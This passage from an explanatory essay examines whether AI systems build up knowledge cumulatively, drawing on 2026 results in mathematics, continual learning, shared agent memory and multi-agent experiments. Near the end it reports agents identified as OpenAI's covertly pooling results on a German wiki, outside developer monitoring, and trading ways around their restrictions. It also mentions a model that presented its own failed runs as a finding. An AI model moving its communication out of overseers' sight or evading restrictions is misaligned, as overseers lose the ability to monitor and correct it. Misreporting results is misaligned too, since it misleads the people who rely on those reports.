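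Go is a favourable case because its rules are complete and every game has a winner. A program can test its ideas millions of times without interacting with the outside world.

### The discoveries of 2026

Mathematics is a more serious test, because mathematicians value new ideas and had already spent decades on the best-known open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

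The most famous of them was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November while working with internal Claude models. No one had written a proof before then, so a system that could only pass on what people had written could not have provided one.

OpenAI released the largest single batch, 722 papers on 372 open problems, on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that it counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Most results took about three hours of ordinary computing each. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics.

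Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples, so the model does not seem to have succeeded mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can take more patience than insight.

Many of these proofs seem to draw on the culture overhang. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. The ideas were already in print, but no person had applied them to these problems. Similarly, OpenAI's 199-page paper on the zeta function proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's full proof. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two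 existing methods compatible.

This is close to the recombination that Farrell and colleagues thought possible. People make many of their discoveries the same way, as Whitney did with the cotton gin, so it would be odd to call it invention when people do it and retrieval when AI systems do. Some of the new papers also build on one another. One shows that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation made from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other results from the same release. AI systems are therefore already adding to the knowledge they draw on.

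How they found the results also matters for the comparison with libraries. Anthropic has described how Claude reached an earlier result on the zeta function. A staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After another prompt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model working on parts of the task. They wrote hundreds of programs, tested their ideas against known values, and reviewed one another's work. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they found a new bound.

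Forming an idea, testing it and dropping it when it fails is much of what Farrell and colleagues thought large models could not do. They might reply that a model with tools and a way to check its work is no longer just a large model, and they left room for systems of that kind. Their classification would then hold, but they were still wrong to think such systems were very far off. Their account of where the ability came from also holds, since the models learned from centuries of human mathematics.

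### Why mathematics may not be typical

A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. Proof checkers such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof written in a suitable language, and 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in this form. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. After 3,000 attempts, it has a 95 per cent chance of having found at least one, and the checker can identify it without anyone having to read 3,000 plausible arguments.

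Security flaws in software are also easy to check, since a researcher can try to exploit them. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August survey, found that most of the extra flaws reported that year in cURL and OpenSSL, which are both widely used software, showed signs of AI involvement. For Firefox and Microsoft products, AI accounted for only a small share of the increase. Records of flaws that attackers have used also grew much more slowly than records of known flaws, so a rise in discoveries need not produce an equal rise in their effects.

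Most research has no such checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In an earlier round of the tests, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. A system would need that judgement to decide which of its results to keep and build on. In one small experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It limited their output too tightly, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A proof checker would not have caught this mistake in interpretation, because the calculation was sound.

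A score to aim for does not always help either, especially when each attempt is expensive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the best attempt to invent a new training method achieved 15 per cent of the gain from a method people had recently devised.

A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes a project in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's papers and founded a journal. At the laboratory where the project began, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own mistakes before their studies were published. Overall, the agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) likewise reports rigorous research that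 still needed human guidance. The agents mostly studied small language models, on topics that people had chosen, which may have left them less room for originality.

James Evans, who helped propose the cultural-technology view, has since tested what models suggest in other sciences. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models that reason before answering explored a wider range of ideas than those that don't. But no model proposed a null hypothesis, which states that a supposed effect doesn't exist, unless someone asked for one. People proposed them more freely. The ratings are an imperfect guide to originality, because the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued likely ideas over new ones.

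Even in mathematics, a checker cannot determine which questions are worth answering. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that AI systems are using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most lead nowhere. The problems that AI systems solved in 2026 were largely ones people had already identified as important, and that selection was also part of the culture the systems inherited.

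Solving a problem also doesn't immediately give anyone the power to do something new. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. He had no doubt that uses would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas, unless people chose to leave the understanding to AI as well.

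## What could AI systems do with accumulated knowledge that people cannot?

Most of an AI model's knowledge is stored in its weights. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them exactly, and the copy has all of that knowledge immediately. Mathematicians, by contrast, each have to work through a new proof before they can use it, after years of training that every student has to repeat.

What an AI model has learned can outlast any particular machine, because digital computers all run a given program in the same way. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, contrasts this with what he calls mortal computing. A mortal computer learns to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, so what it learns is useless in any other machine and is lost when its hardware fails. It can pass on its knowledge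 only by having a younger machine imitate its outputs, which is "a slow and painful process". Brains have the same limitation. Digital computers avoid it, but they use far more energy than brains.

### Numbers, speed and inheritance

A company that needs a thousand more good engineers has to find or train them, but it would need to train an AI engineer only once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explores this idea in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay about future AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. A firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Because the cost of training would be spread across all the copies, it would be worth training the system far more deeply than any person. A successful firm could also copy itself, which human firms can't do because their methods depend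 on particular people. Patel gave this picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right.

AI systems can also work faster than people and without breaks. An agent working around the clock at ten times a person's pace does 1,680 hours' worth of work in a week, about as much as a full-time employee does in a year.

Exact copying works only between models of the same design. Developers can pass knowledge to a different model by training it on text that the first one writes, a method called distillation. A model can write millions of lessons, far more than a human teacher could. According to Turing Post, most distillation in 2026 happens within individual laboratories, which train new models on the output of their own earlier ones. Distillation can also pass on unwanted traits without anyone noticing, especially if both models started from the same weights.

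Agents can store notes, code or lessons outside their weights, and this shared memory gives a new model another way to inherit knowledge. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model that can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Each task needs half of that space and adds 1,000 tokens of notes. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer has released a better model, which inherits the notes and condenses them to make room for more. People also leave notes for their successors, but they take much of what they know with them when they leave.

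### Pooling what copies learn

Copies of a model can learn from different data and then combine the results. Each copy works out how it would change its weights in response to the data it saw, and then every copy makes the average of all these changes. If *n* copies start with weights *w* and want to make changes Δ₁ to Δₙ, they all end up with

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/*n*

After copies of an AI model exchange what they have learned, they are identical again and can repeat the process. In a 2026 podcast interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits this way. *Hinton*, a set of notes on his ideas, puts a spoken sentence at about 100 bits. At one sentence every five seconds, a person would need about 1,600 years to speak a trillion bits.

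This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because a trillion bits of weight changes don't contain that much new knowledge. A copy that has read one report can pass on only what it learned from that report. Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If only one copy in a thousand has learned something, the average includes that change at a thousandth of its strength, unless developers give it extra weight. Even so, the method works in training, where developers divide the data among many machines. Hinton credits it with letting chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person.

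Patel's essay goes further and describes a hypothetical central AI that manages a company the size of Google. The AI sends out specialized copies of itself and uses written summaries and direct edits to its weights, as well as averaging, to absorb what they learn.

### Applying Henrich's formula to AI

Patel quotes Henrich's description of societies as "collective brains" and gives two main reasons to expect AI firms to accumulate knowledge faster than people. They would have huge populations, and they would transfer knowledge perfectly. Henrich's formula offers a way to compare these advantages. In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled one, a typical copy falls short by α, and β measures how much the results vary. If copying involves no loss, α is zero and average skill rises in each generation by

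β(0.577 + ln *N*)

This is positive for a population of any size. The table compares such a skill with one that people find fairly hard to copy, with β set to 1. The figures are changes in average skill per generation.

| | 1,000 learners | 1,000,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Lossy copying (α = 7) | +0.48 | +7.39 |
| Lossless copying (α = 0) | +7.48 | +14.39 |

For a thousand learners, eliminating the loss increases the rate of progress about as much as having 1,100 times as many learners. The gain from numbers is logarithmic, so going from a thousand learners to a million adds 6.9 in both rows. With lossless copying, that thousandfold increase slightly less than doubles the rate of progress.

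Speed makes a bigger difference. Halving the length of a generation doubles the progress made in a year. If AI systems could try variations, find the best one and copy it within a day, they would complete more than 9,000 generations in the 25 years that a human generation takes. In this model, accurate copying and speed give AI systems a greater advantage than numbers do. However, a generation can't be shorter than the time it takes to test the results.

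Perfect copying also has a drawback in this model. If every copy is identical and does the same thing, β is zero as well as α, and nothing improves. People produce some variation by accident when they make mistakes, but AI systems would have to try different things deliberately. They can do this safely, since a system can save its old version while it tests a new one.

The most demanding assumption is that learners can tell which result is best. If they chose at random whom to copy, the term ln *N* would disappear from the formula and a million learners would do no better than one. Most research has no automatic way to identify the best result. The formula also keeps β constant as a skill advances, whereas real improvements often get harder to find.

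### Copies that make the same mistakes

The formula counts independent learners, and copies of one model are not fully independent. Given the same problem, they are likely to try similar approaches and overlook the same things. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), counts fewer than five prominent AI minds and considers them quite similar because developers trained them on roughly the same data. He offers no measurement of how similar they are.

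Suppose that a million copies are equivalent to only 100 independent learners. With lossless copying, the gain per generation falls from 14.39 to 5.18, a little over a third of its original value. This loss is serious, but small relative to the 99.99 per cent reduction in the effective number of learners.

Shared blind spots do more damage when copies of an AI system check one another's work. If a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 10 per cent of the time, three independent reviewers will all miss it in one case out of 1,000, but three that always make the same mistakes will all miss it in one case out of ten. The false result then enters the shared stock of knowledge, and exact copying preserves it as reliably as a true one.

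Developers can make copies of an AI system behave differently by giving them different instructions or data. Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse once they learn from their own experience. But if the systems keep pooling everything they learn, they will become alike again. In Derex and Boyd's experiment with virtual remedies, groups made more progress when their members could see only part of what others had found.

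A million AI copies that had each learned different things could also be far more expensive to run than a million identical ones, because a computer can load one set of weights and use it for thousands of conversations at once. By Patel's rough calculation, DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to run efficiently. Someone who ran a personal version of the weights for a single stream might need over 100 times as much computing for the same work. Copies could avoid much of this expense if their differences fitted into small additions to a shared set of weights.

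### Learning after release

Copies of an AI system can pool lessons from their work only if they retain those lessons. Continual learning is researchers' term for the ability to keep acquiring knowledge without losing what one already knows. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses the term for both changes to a model's weights and changes to what an agent stores outside them.

Most released models take in new information without changing their weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a leading model's weights at release. Claude can seem to remember a user, for example, because it consults a separate database of earlier chats. Training a network on something new can also overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers first observed in small networks more than 35 years ago.

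Patel thinks notes are a poor substitute for changing a model's weights. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom tries it once, writes notes for the next, and leaves. He argues that however long the line, no set of notes will let a beginner play well at the first attempt, because the experience eventually has to get into one person's brain. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, disagrees. He thinks the difficulty is giving models the right information at the right time, and expects that managing this information better will produce something that feels like rapid learning.

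Experiments in 2026 give each of them some support. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on sequences of tasks. Methods that revised a model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, did best when facts changed but was sensitive to unreliable rewards. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates an agent's weights while it is in use and trains repeatedly on stored records of its past attempts. On an adversarial task, this led to less forgetting and better performance on later tasks than keeping the experience in the model's context, the text it is processing.

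*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that retained experience saved agents from exploring the same things again, but could also lead them to skip checks that the current task required.

A model can edit its own weights. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that a model with 27 billion weights examined its failures on mathematics problems and edited its weights to correct them. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. The edit addressed the model's tendency to run out of space before finishing an answer, so it is better evidence that a model can correct a recurring fault than that it can store a growing body of knowledge.

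Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. In August, Patel still described it as a future development. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though he has cofounded a company to build agents that learn continually.

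Even if continual learning were technically solved, developers might not let released models keep changing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning after release is the loss of certification. Performance tests and safety reviews apply to one exact set of weights, so any change puts their results in doubt. If a model also pooled lessons from its users, some users might try to teach it something harmful.

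### Training on model output

If a model's weights stay fixed after release, new lessons enter the weights mainly when developers train the next model. That model can lose knowledge if earlier models wrote much of its training text. Sutton and his cofounder, Khurram Javed, call such synthetic data "a big mistake" and want agents to learn from their own experience instead.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested what happens when models learn from one another's writing for ten generations. The study used two small language models, each with about seven billion weights. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy then wrote the passages for the next generation. The procedure resembles Kirby's experiment with invented words.

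Rare forms disappeared first. After ten generations, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 per cent of its original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Rare irregular verbs became regular, so that "wrung" turned into "wringed", while common ones such as "went" mostly survived.

The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70 per cent of the passages each time made almost no difference. In another version, a larger model rated the passages on qualities such as consistency and how well a reader could recover their information. But when the researchers kept the highest-rated 70 per cent, the score ended at 0.48. Repeated copying preserved the structure only when the researchers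 selected the better passages, much as Henrich's learners have to recognize the best result.

These conditions were harsher than those in a typical laboratory, because each generation learned only from the previous one's output. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding generated text to the original data, instead of replacing that data, prevented collapse. In their own experiment, irregular verb forms declined by 15 per cent even with the quality filter, so developers who want to preserve rare knowledge have good reason to keep the original human writing in the training data.

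## Do AI agents build up tools and knowledge in practice?

AI agents can use shared memory to pass on what they learn, without their developers having to train a new model. In 2026, several teams tested whether groups of agents accumulate knowledge this way or only share what each agent could have found alone.

### How an agent keeps a lesson

An agent first attempts a task and gets feedback, such as an error message or a test result. It then writes a short lesson or saves the program that worked, with a description of when to use it. When it gets a new task, the agent searches the descriptions and adds the most relevant lessons and programs to its context. If a lesson proves wrong or too narrow, the agent revises it.

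Suppose an agent that does a company's accounts misreads a bank statement because the bank puts the month before the day. It stores a note about date formats, reads the note before it opens the next statement, and gets the dates right. When a second bank's statement puts the day first, it rewrites the note to record which format each bank uses. The agent makes these corrections without any change to the model's weights.

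In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built an early agent of this kind, Voyager, to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. For each new task, Voyager used GPT-4 to write a short program, revised it until it worked in the game, and added it to a skill library. Later programs could call earlier ones, so the agent did not have to work out how to collect wood every time it needed some.

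Many agents now use skill files, written procedures that a model reads when it works on a task. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) point out that agents can already download one another's skills from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Skill files are ordinary text, so an agent can copy one exactly and then improve it.

### What a bank of lessons adds

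*EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a shared memory helps. The system stores lessons in a bank managed by two small models. One model writes and revises the lessons and decides which part of an image to keep with each. The other sorts related lessons into a tree, summarizes groups of them as general rules, and selects whatever fits a new question, if anything does.

Agents filled the bank by working through 1,000 practice questions. The researchers then stopped updating it and gave agents one attempt at each of 4,538 new questions from eleven benchmarks, which covered reading documents, turning images into code, mathematics with diagrams, and visual reasoning. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. The researchers used two, Codex and DeepSeek Harness, each with two open models. The bank raised the average score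 by 1.7 to 4.9 points, depending on the harness and model.

The bank of lessons also helped a stronger commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, although the researchers did not rebuild it for that model. Luna's score rose from 63.8 to 66.5 on reading documents, from 65.8 to 67.5 on turning images into code, from 51.2 to 57.2 on mathematics with diagrams, and from 11.1 to 14.6 on visual reasoning. The average gain was about 3.5 points. The agent had the rest of Codex's tools both with and without the bank, so this gain measures only what the bank added.

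Having a memory can also make an agent worse. When the researchers stored the lessons as a plain list instead of a tree, Codex scored 52.2 on reading documents, compared with 57.1 with no memory and 67.3 with the tree. An earlier shared-memory system, Agent-KB, lowered Codex's average over the eleven benchmarks from 49.3 to 45.7 and halved its score on one test of turning images into code. Even with the tree, one Codex agent's score on questions about long documents fell from 79.5 to 66.1. A lesson that doesn't apply takes up space in the agent's context and may mislead it, so as the store of lessons grows, the agent needs a reliable way to leave most of them out.

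Written lessons let agents with different models or harnesses share what they have learned without further training. A bank of lessons that Codex had filled while running the Qwen model raised the average score by 3.2 points when Codex ran the Gemma model, and by 4.2 points when DeepSeek Harness ran Qwen.

Zeng and colleagues also had one harness fill a bank from 1,000 questions and a second harness use and extend it on 1,000 more, then retested the first. Codex's average rose from 53.5 to 55.7 and DeepSeek Harness's from 53.4 to 56.6. Some of this gain may have come from the extra practice questions rather than the second contributor, because the experiment added both at once. On one document test, DeepSeek Harness gained more than 13 points from lessons that Codex had added, but Codex, the stronger system on that test, lost 4.5 points after DeepSeek Harness extended its bank. Learners in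 Henrich's model copy only the most skilled person, whereas a shared bank can include lessons from weaker contributors.

None of this shows that the bank contained anything one agent could not have worked out alone. A separate test gives some idea of what a lone agent can do with more time. Agents with no bank could try each question up to five times and revise their notes after each attempt, but they were not told the right answer. The table compares their scores with those of agents that had a bank from their own system's practice but only one attempt. All the agents ran Qwen.

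| | Codex, bank and one attempt | Codex, up to five attempts | DeepSeek, bank and one attempt | DeepSeek, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | 68.5 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 64.5 |
| Images to code | 61.7 | 56.6 | 61.2 | 65.8 |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 48.6 | 49.6 | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| Visual reasoning | 16.3 | 13.9 | 23.3 | 35.1 |

With DeepSeek Harness, the lone agent that kept trying did better than the bank on all four tests, though it took more than twice as long as an agent that tried once without memory. With Codex, the bank did better on three of the four. On this evidence, the bank mostly replaced effort agents would otherwise have spent on each question. EpiCon therefore shows social learning between AI systems but does not pass the stricter test of cumulative culture.

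### Agents that choose when to copy

In EpiCon, the agents shared by design. Jha and colleagues instead let each agent decide whether to copy, and rewarded it only for its own results. Copying is useful only if another agent has searched, and each agent would prefer to leave the searching to others.

They also counted the full cost. Every token that any agent spent went into the total, including the tokens behind each skill that others later copied. If *J*(*C*) is a group's average performance once it has spent *C* tokens, the advantage of sharing is

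*J*(*C*) with sharing − *J*(*C*) without sharing

Both groups have the same number of agents, so a positive result can't come simply from having more of them.

In the first experiment, ten agents played 100 rounds on 25 slot machines with different average payouts. In each round, an agent could look at which machine one of the others had just played and what that agent had won before choosing its own. Thinking, looking and playing all drew on the same allowance of 4,096 tokens. A simple hand-written rule that used no language model earned about 0.26 more per round when it could look at others. None of the three fairly small language models tested showed a clear gain for the same number of tokens. One, GPT-OSS-20B, earned only about half as much per token when it could look at others as when it couldn't.

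In 93 per cent of the cases that could be compared, its agents copied a machine with a higher average payout than the best one they had found alone. But once agents could see a good machine, they crowded onto it and stopped trying the rest. Agents running another model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes used so many tokens deciding whether and whom to watch that they had none left to play. They completed a play in 81 per cent of rounds, compared with 98 per cent when they worked alone.

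The researchers tried to fix both problems. In one version they reserved half of each agent's tokens for playing. In another they blocked copying in a random 15 per cent of turns and made the agent choose an untried machine. Both changes worked as intended, but the agents that shared still gained no reliable advantage over those that didn't.

The second experiment used skill files because agents can improve them, unlike slot machines. Groups of five agents wrote and revised these files, which gave instructions for a test where each answer must meet several requirements that a program can check. The agents practised on 100 examples for 49 rounds, and the researchers then tested the files on 200 new examples. There were six groups in each condition for each of two larger models.

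| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of sharing at equal cost, in percentage points | 0.14 ± 0.35 | 0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Share of rounds spent looking at another agent's skill | 36% | 8% |
| Separate lines of skills at the end, with sharing | 1 | 2.3 |
| Separate lines of skills at the end, without sharing | 4.8 | 5 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, and neither advantage is distinguishable from zero. Sharing did help GLM's agents find useful skills sooner, but those working alone had nearly caught up by the end. Sharing also let GPT-OSS's agents reach about the same accuracy with a third fewer tokens, partly because they could skip the 100-example test required for every newly written skill.

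Sharing narrowed the search, as the bottom two rows of the table show. A line of skills is all the skills that descend from one agent's first revision of the original file. Five GPT-OSS agents working alone ended with nearly five lines, but five that shared ended with one.

Agents in these groups built on one another's work, as in Tomasello's ratchet. By the last round, 83 per cent of GPT-OSS's skills and 57 per cent of GLM's had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. Yet the groups ended up about where independent agents would have been for the same cost. For copying and improving to produce cumulative culture, the improvements must also add up to more than a lone learner would have found in the meantime.

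When the researchers gave each GLM agent exactly four chances to look at others, agents that spread those chances over the whole run finished 2.4 points above those that used all four in the first ten rounds, and 3 points above agents that never looked. Waiting gave the other agents time to write something worth copying. Derex and Boyd's human groups likewise gained from limited contact.

The models also seem to have been bad at deciding when to copy. The researchers replaced their decisions with simple rules, one of which chose at random between revising a skill and copying one. Groups that followed these rules used less than a quarter as many tokens as a standard program for improving skills alone, and scored within about a point of it. With equal token use, the random rule put GLM about 1.6 points ahead.

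More capable models might choose better. The task also gave the agents little reason to consult one another, because all the agents in a group ran the same model and practised on the same 100 examples.

### Agents that combine partial results

An experiment in theoretical physics had a very different result. In a fractional Chern insulator, electrons act together like particles that carry a fraction of an electron's charge. Physicists would like to use such states in quantum computers, but a little heat destroys them because only a small energy gap separates them from ordinary disturbed states. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 5.5 to widen this gap in a mathematical model. Up to 48 agents shared ideas and results on a message board, with no central coordinator, and a program checked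 each candidate by calculating its energy levels.

The researchers used two starting models. On the first, the best swarm widened the gap by a factor of 10.8, while six agents working alone widened it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2. On the second, the best swarm reached a factor of 16.3. Three of the six lone agents found nothing that passed all the checks, and the other three reached 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5.

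Zhang and colleagues traced how one swarm of 18 agents reached its best result. The agents could adjust the amplitude (height) and phase (position of the peaks) of the electrons' waves. One agent found the first improvement, a factor of 1.3, by making three changes to amplitude. Another raised it to 2.4 by making selective changes to phase. A third collected the kinds of change that six agents had found useful and searched over all of them at once, which gave 2.9. It then pushed the values to the edge of the permitted range, which gave 8.1, and refined the result to 10.6.

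Large gains required changing amplitude and phase together, and some agents had found the useful amplitude changes while others had found the useful phase changes. In the swarm, 45 per cent of requests to the checking program changed both, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of requests from agents working alone.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI agents can produce something together that one of them would not reach alone. However, the comparison does not hold total resources equal. Each agent in a swarm used fewer tokens and checks than a lone agent, but a swarm of 18 can still use far more in total. A larger group also has more chances to get lucky, and on the second model the best lone agent was not very far behind. The individual agents in the swarm were no more inventive than the lone agents. In the first two hours, the swarm's 18 members tried 38 search strategies between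 them, about two each, while two lone agents tried six, or three each.

The better evidence is that the lone agents rarely changed both features. A dozen more agents working the same way would probably have missed the large gains too, because they would rarely have tried the combined changes that produced them. A lone agent told to change both might have found those gains, which would mean the swarm's advantage came more from its approach than from greater ability.

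### Why the results differ

A calculation shows how the same kind of sharing can have such different effects. Suppose ten agents each independently have a 10 per cent chance of finding a solution. The chance that at least one finds it is 65 per cent, whether or not they share. Sharing saves the others from having to search, but it does not make the group more likely to find the solution.

Now suppose the solution has two parts, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of finding each part. A single agent has only a 1 per cent chance of finding both, so the chance that at least one of ten isolated agents succeeds is about 10 per cent. If the agents share what they find, different agents can find the two parts, and the chance rises to 42 per cent.

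Sharing can also make agents less likely to find a solution. If eight of the ten agents stop searching because they expect to copy the others, the chance that any agent finds a one-part solution drops from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. All of these figures are based on the assumption that the agents' chances are independent, which is too optimistic for copies of one model.

Each slot machine was a complete answer, so there was nothing to combine. The physics problem had parts that fitted together, and a program the agents could use to check whether a new combination was an improvement. Without that program, they would have had to guess which of the many possible combinations to keep. EpiCon is somewhere in between. Its bank can hold lessons about maps and lessons about charts without them competing, so more contributors can cover more kinds of question, but a single answer draws on only a few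 lessons.

The agents' aims may matter too. The physics agents were all trying to improve the same result, whereas Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent separately. An agent that gains only from its own score has no reason to explore for the benefit of others. Jha and colleagues contrast their agents with those in systems built around a common goal, such as the roughly 10,000 that OpenAI coordinated on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

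### Societies of agents

Human culture consists of many techniques that depend on one another, and two of the 2026 projects tried to create something similar in a simulated world. Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler built SwarmWorld, in which hundreds of initially identical agents build devices from a fixed set of materials. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), the agents also write programs to control what they build. At the end, the researchers remove the agents and test whether the devices still work under disturbances that the agents never saw. The simulator's physical rules determine the result, so a plausible description of a device is not enough.

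*SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) reports a comparison of connected societies with the best result from many isolated searches. The societies developed a wider range of technologies, and that range withstood disturbances better. The isolated searches were still competitive at producing the single strongest device. The researchers concluded that interaction matters most for "building and maintaining a technological ecology", not for finding "one record-setting object".

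Some agents came to specialize in exploring, building or maintaining what others had built, though no one assigned them roles. An agent usually began to reuse a technology after finding an existing device, rather than after receiving a message about it. It could then read and run the program that controlled the device. This makes technology easier for agents to inherit than for people, because an agent can use a working program at once, even without understanding it, whereas someone who finds a well-made parka still has to learn how to sew one.

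Whether SwarmWorld shows cumulative culture depends on what one counts. Taken together, the society's technologies went beyond what the isolated searches produced. But human culture also produces single objects as intricate as a wristwatch, and SwarmWorld's societies had no clear lead over the isolated searches in how intricate their individual objects were.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, the mature society of AI agents formed separate neighbourhoods linked by a few agents. Human groups benefit from similar connections. The study cites earlier work in which groups of language models also innovated most when they were only partly connected.

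*TerraLingua* studies the conditions under which agents' culture builds up. It takes three conditions from research on human culture: agents must pass on knowledge accurately, keep useful changes, and go on refining or recombining what they have kept. Its researchers built a grid-shaped world in which agents have to find food, live for a limited time and can reproduce. The agents can also write texts that stay in the world after their authors die. One agent, running GPT-5.1, wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." Other agents can read and modify these texts.

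The researchers used a separate language model, which they call an AI Anthropologist, to analyse the records without intervening in the simulation. It identified norms of cooperation, division of labour, attempts at government, and texts that descended from earlier texts in branching lines. Runs of the simulation turned out differently, which the researchers traced to particular inventions and ways of organizing. They conclude that lasting texts support more complex behaviour and culture.

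These series of revised texts count as cumulative culture in the looser sense, but they are weak evidence for the stricter one. Language models are trained on many constitutions, rotas and instruction manuals, so a single agent could probably write good rules for a village in one attempt. To show that the long chain of revisions was necessary, someone would have to give one long-lived agent the same world and the same amount of computing, and find that it could not do as well.

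In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied three agents that remembered nothing from one turn to the next. The agents could send messages and edit a shared store of text, but the text decayed, so they had to rewrite anything they wanted to keep. They still began to cooperate, found ways to manage the store, and kept coherent stories going. The experiment isolates one function of culture, which is to let a group keep information that none of its members remembers, provided they keep copying it. But keeping a story going is much easier than solving a problem that was previously out of reach.

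### Shared memory that nobody planned

In all of these experiments, researchers gave the agents a place to leave notes, but agents have also found one for themselves. Import AI (2026) quotes researchers who found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a task that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to ask one another for answers and pool results. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the episode for weeks.

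The agents were saving themselves work, much as GPT-OSS's agents did when they copied skills, and nothing suggests that they discovered anything new to the world. But the case shows that agents can form a shared memory in a place that developers neither built nor monitor. Such a memory can spread unwanted methods as easily as useful ones, since the agents also exchanged ways around their restrictions. Agents will probably have more opportunities to share methods like this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will meet more often in shared code and in markets, and describes it as plausible that their interactions with one another will eventually outnumber those involving people.

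## Would AI systems doing AI research keep accelerating?

Accumulating knowledge about tax law makes agents better at accounting, but accumulating knowledge about how to build AI can let them produce successors that are better at many things, including AI research. Premise 4, that AI systems' gains help them gain more, rests mainly on this possibility.

### Civilization already improves itself

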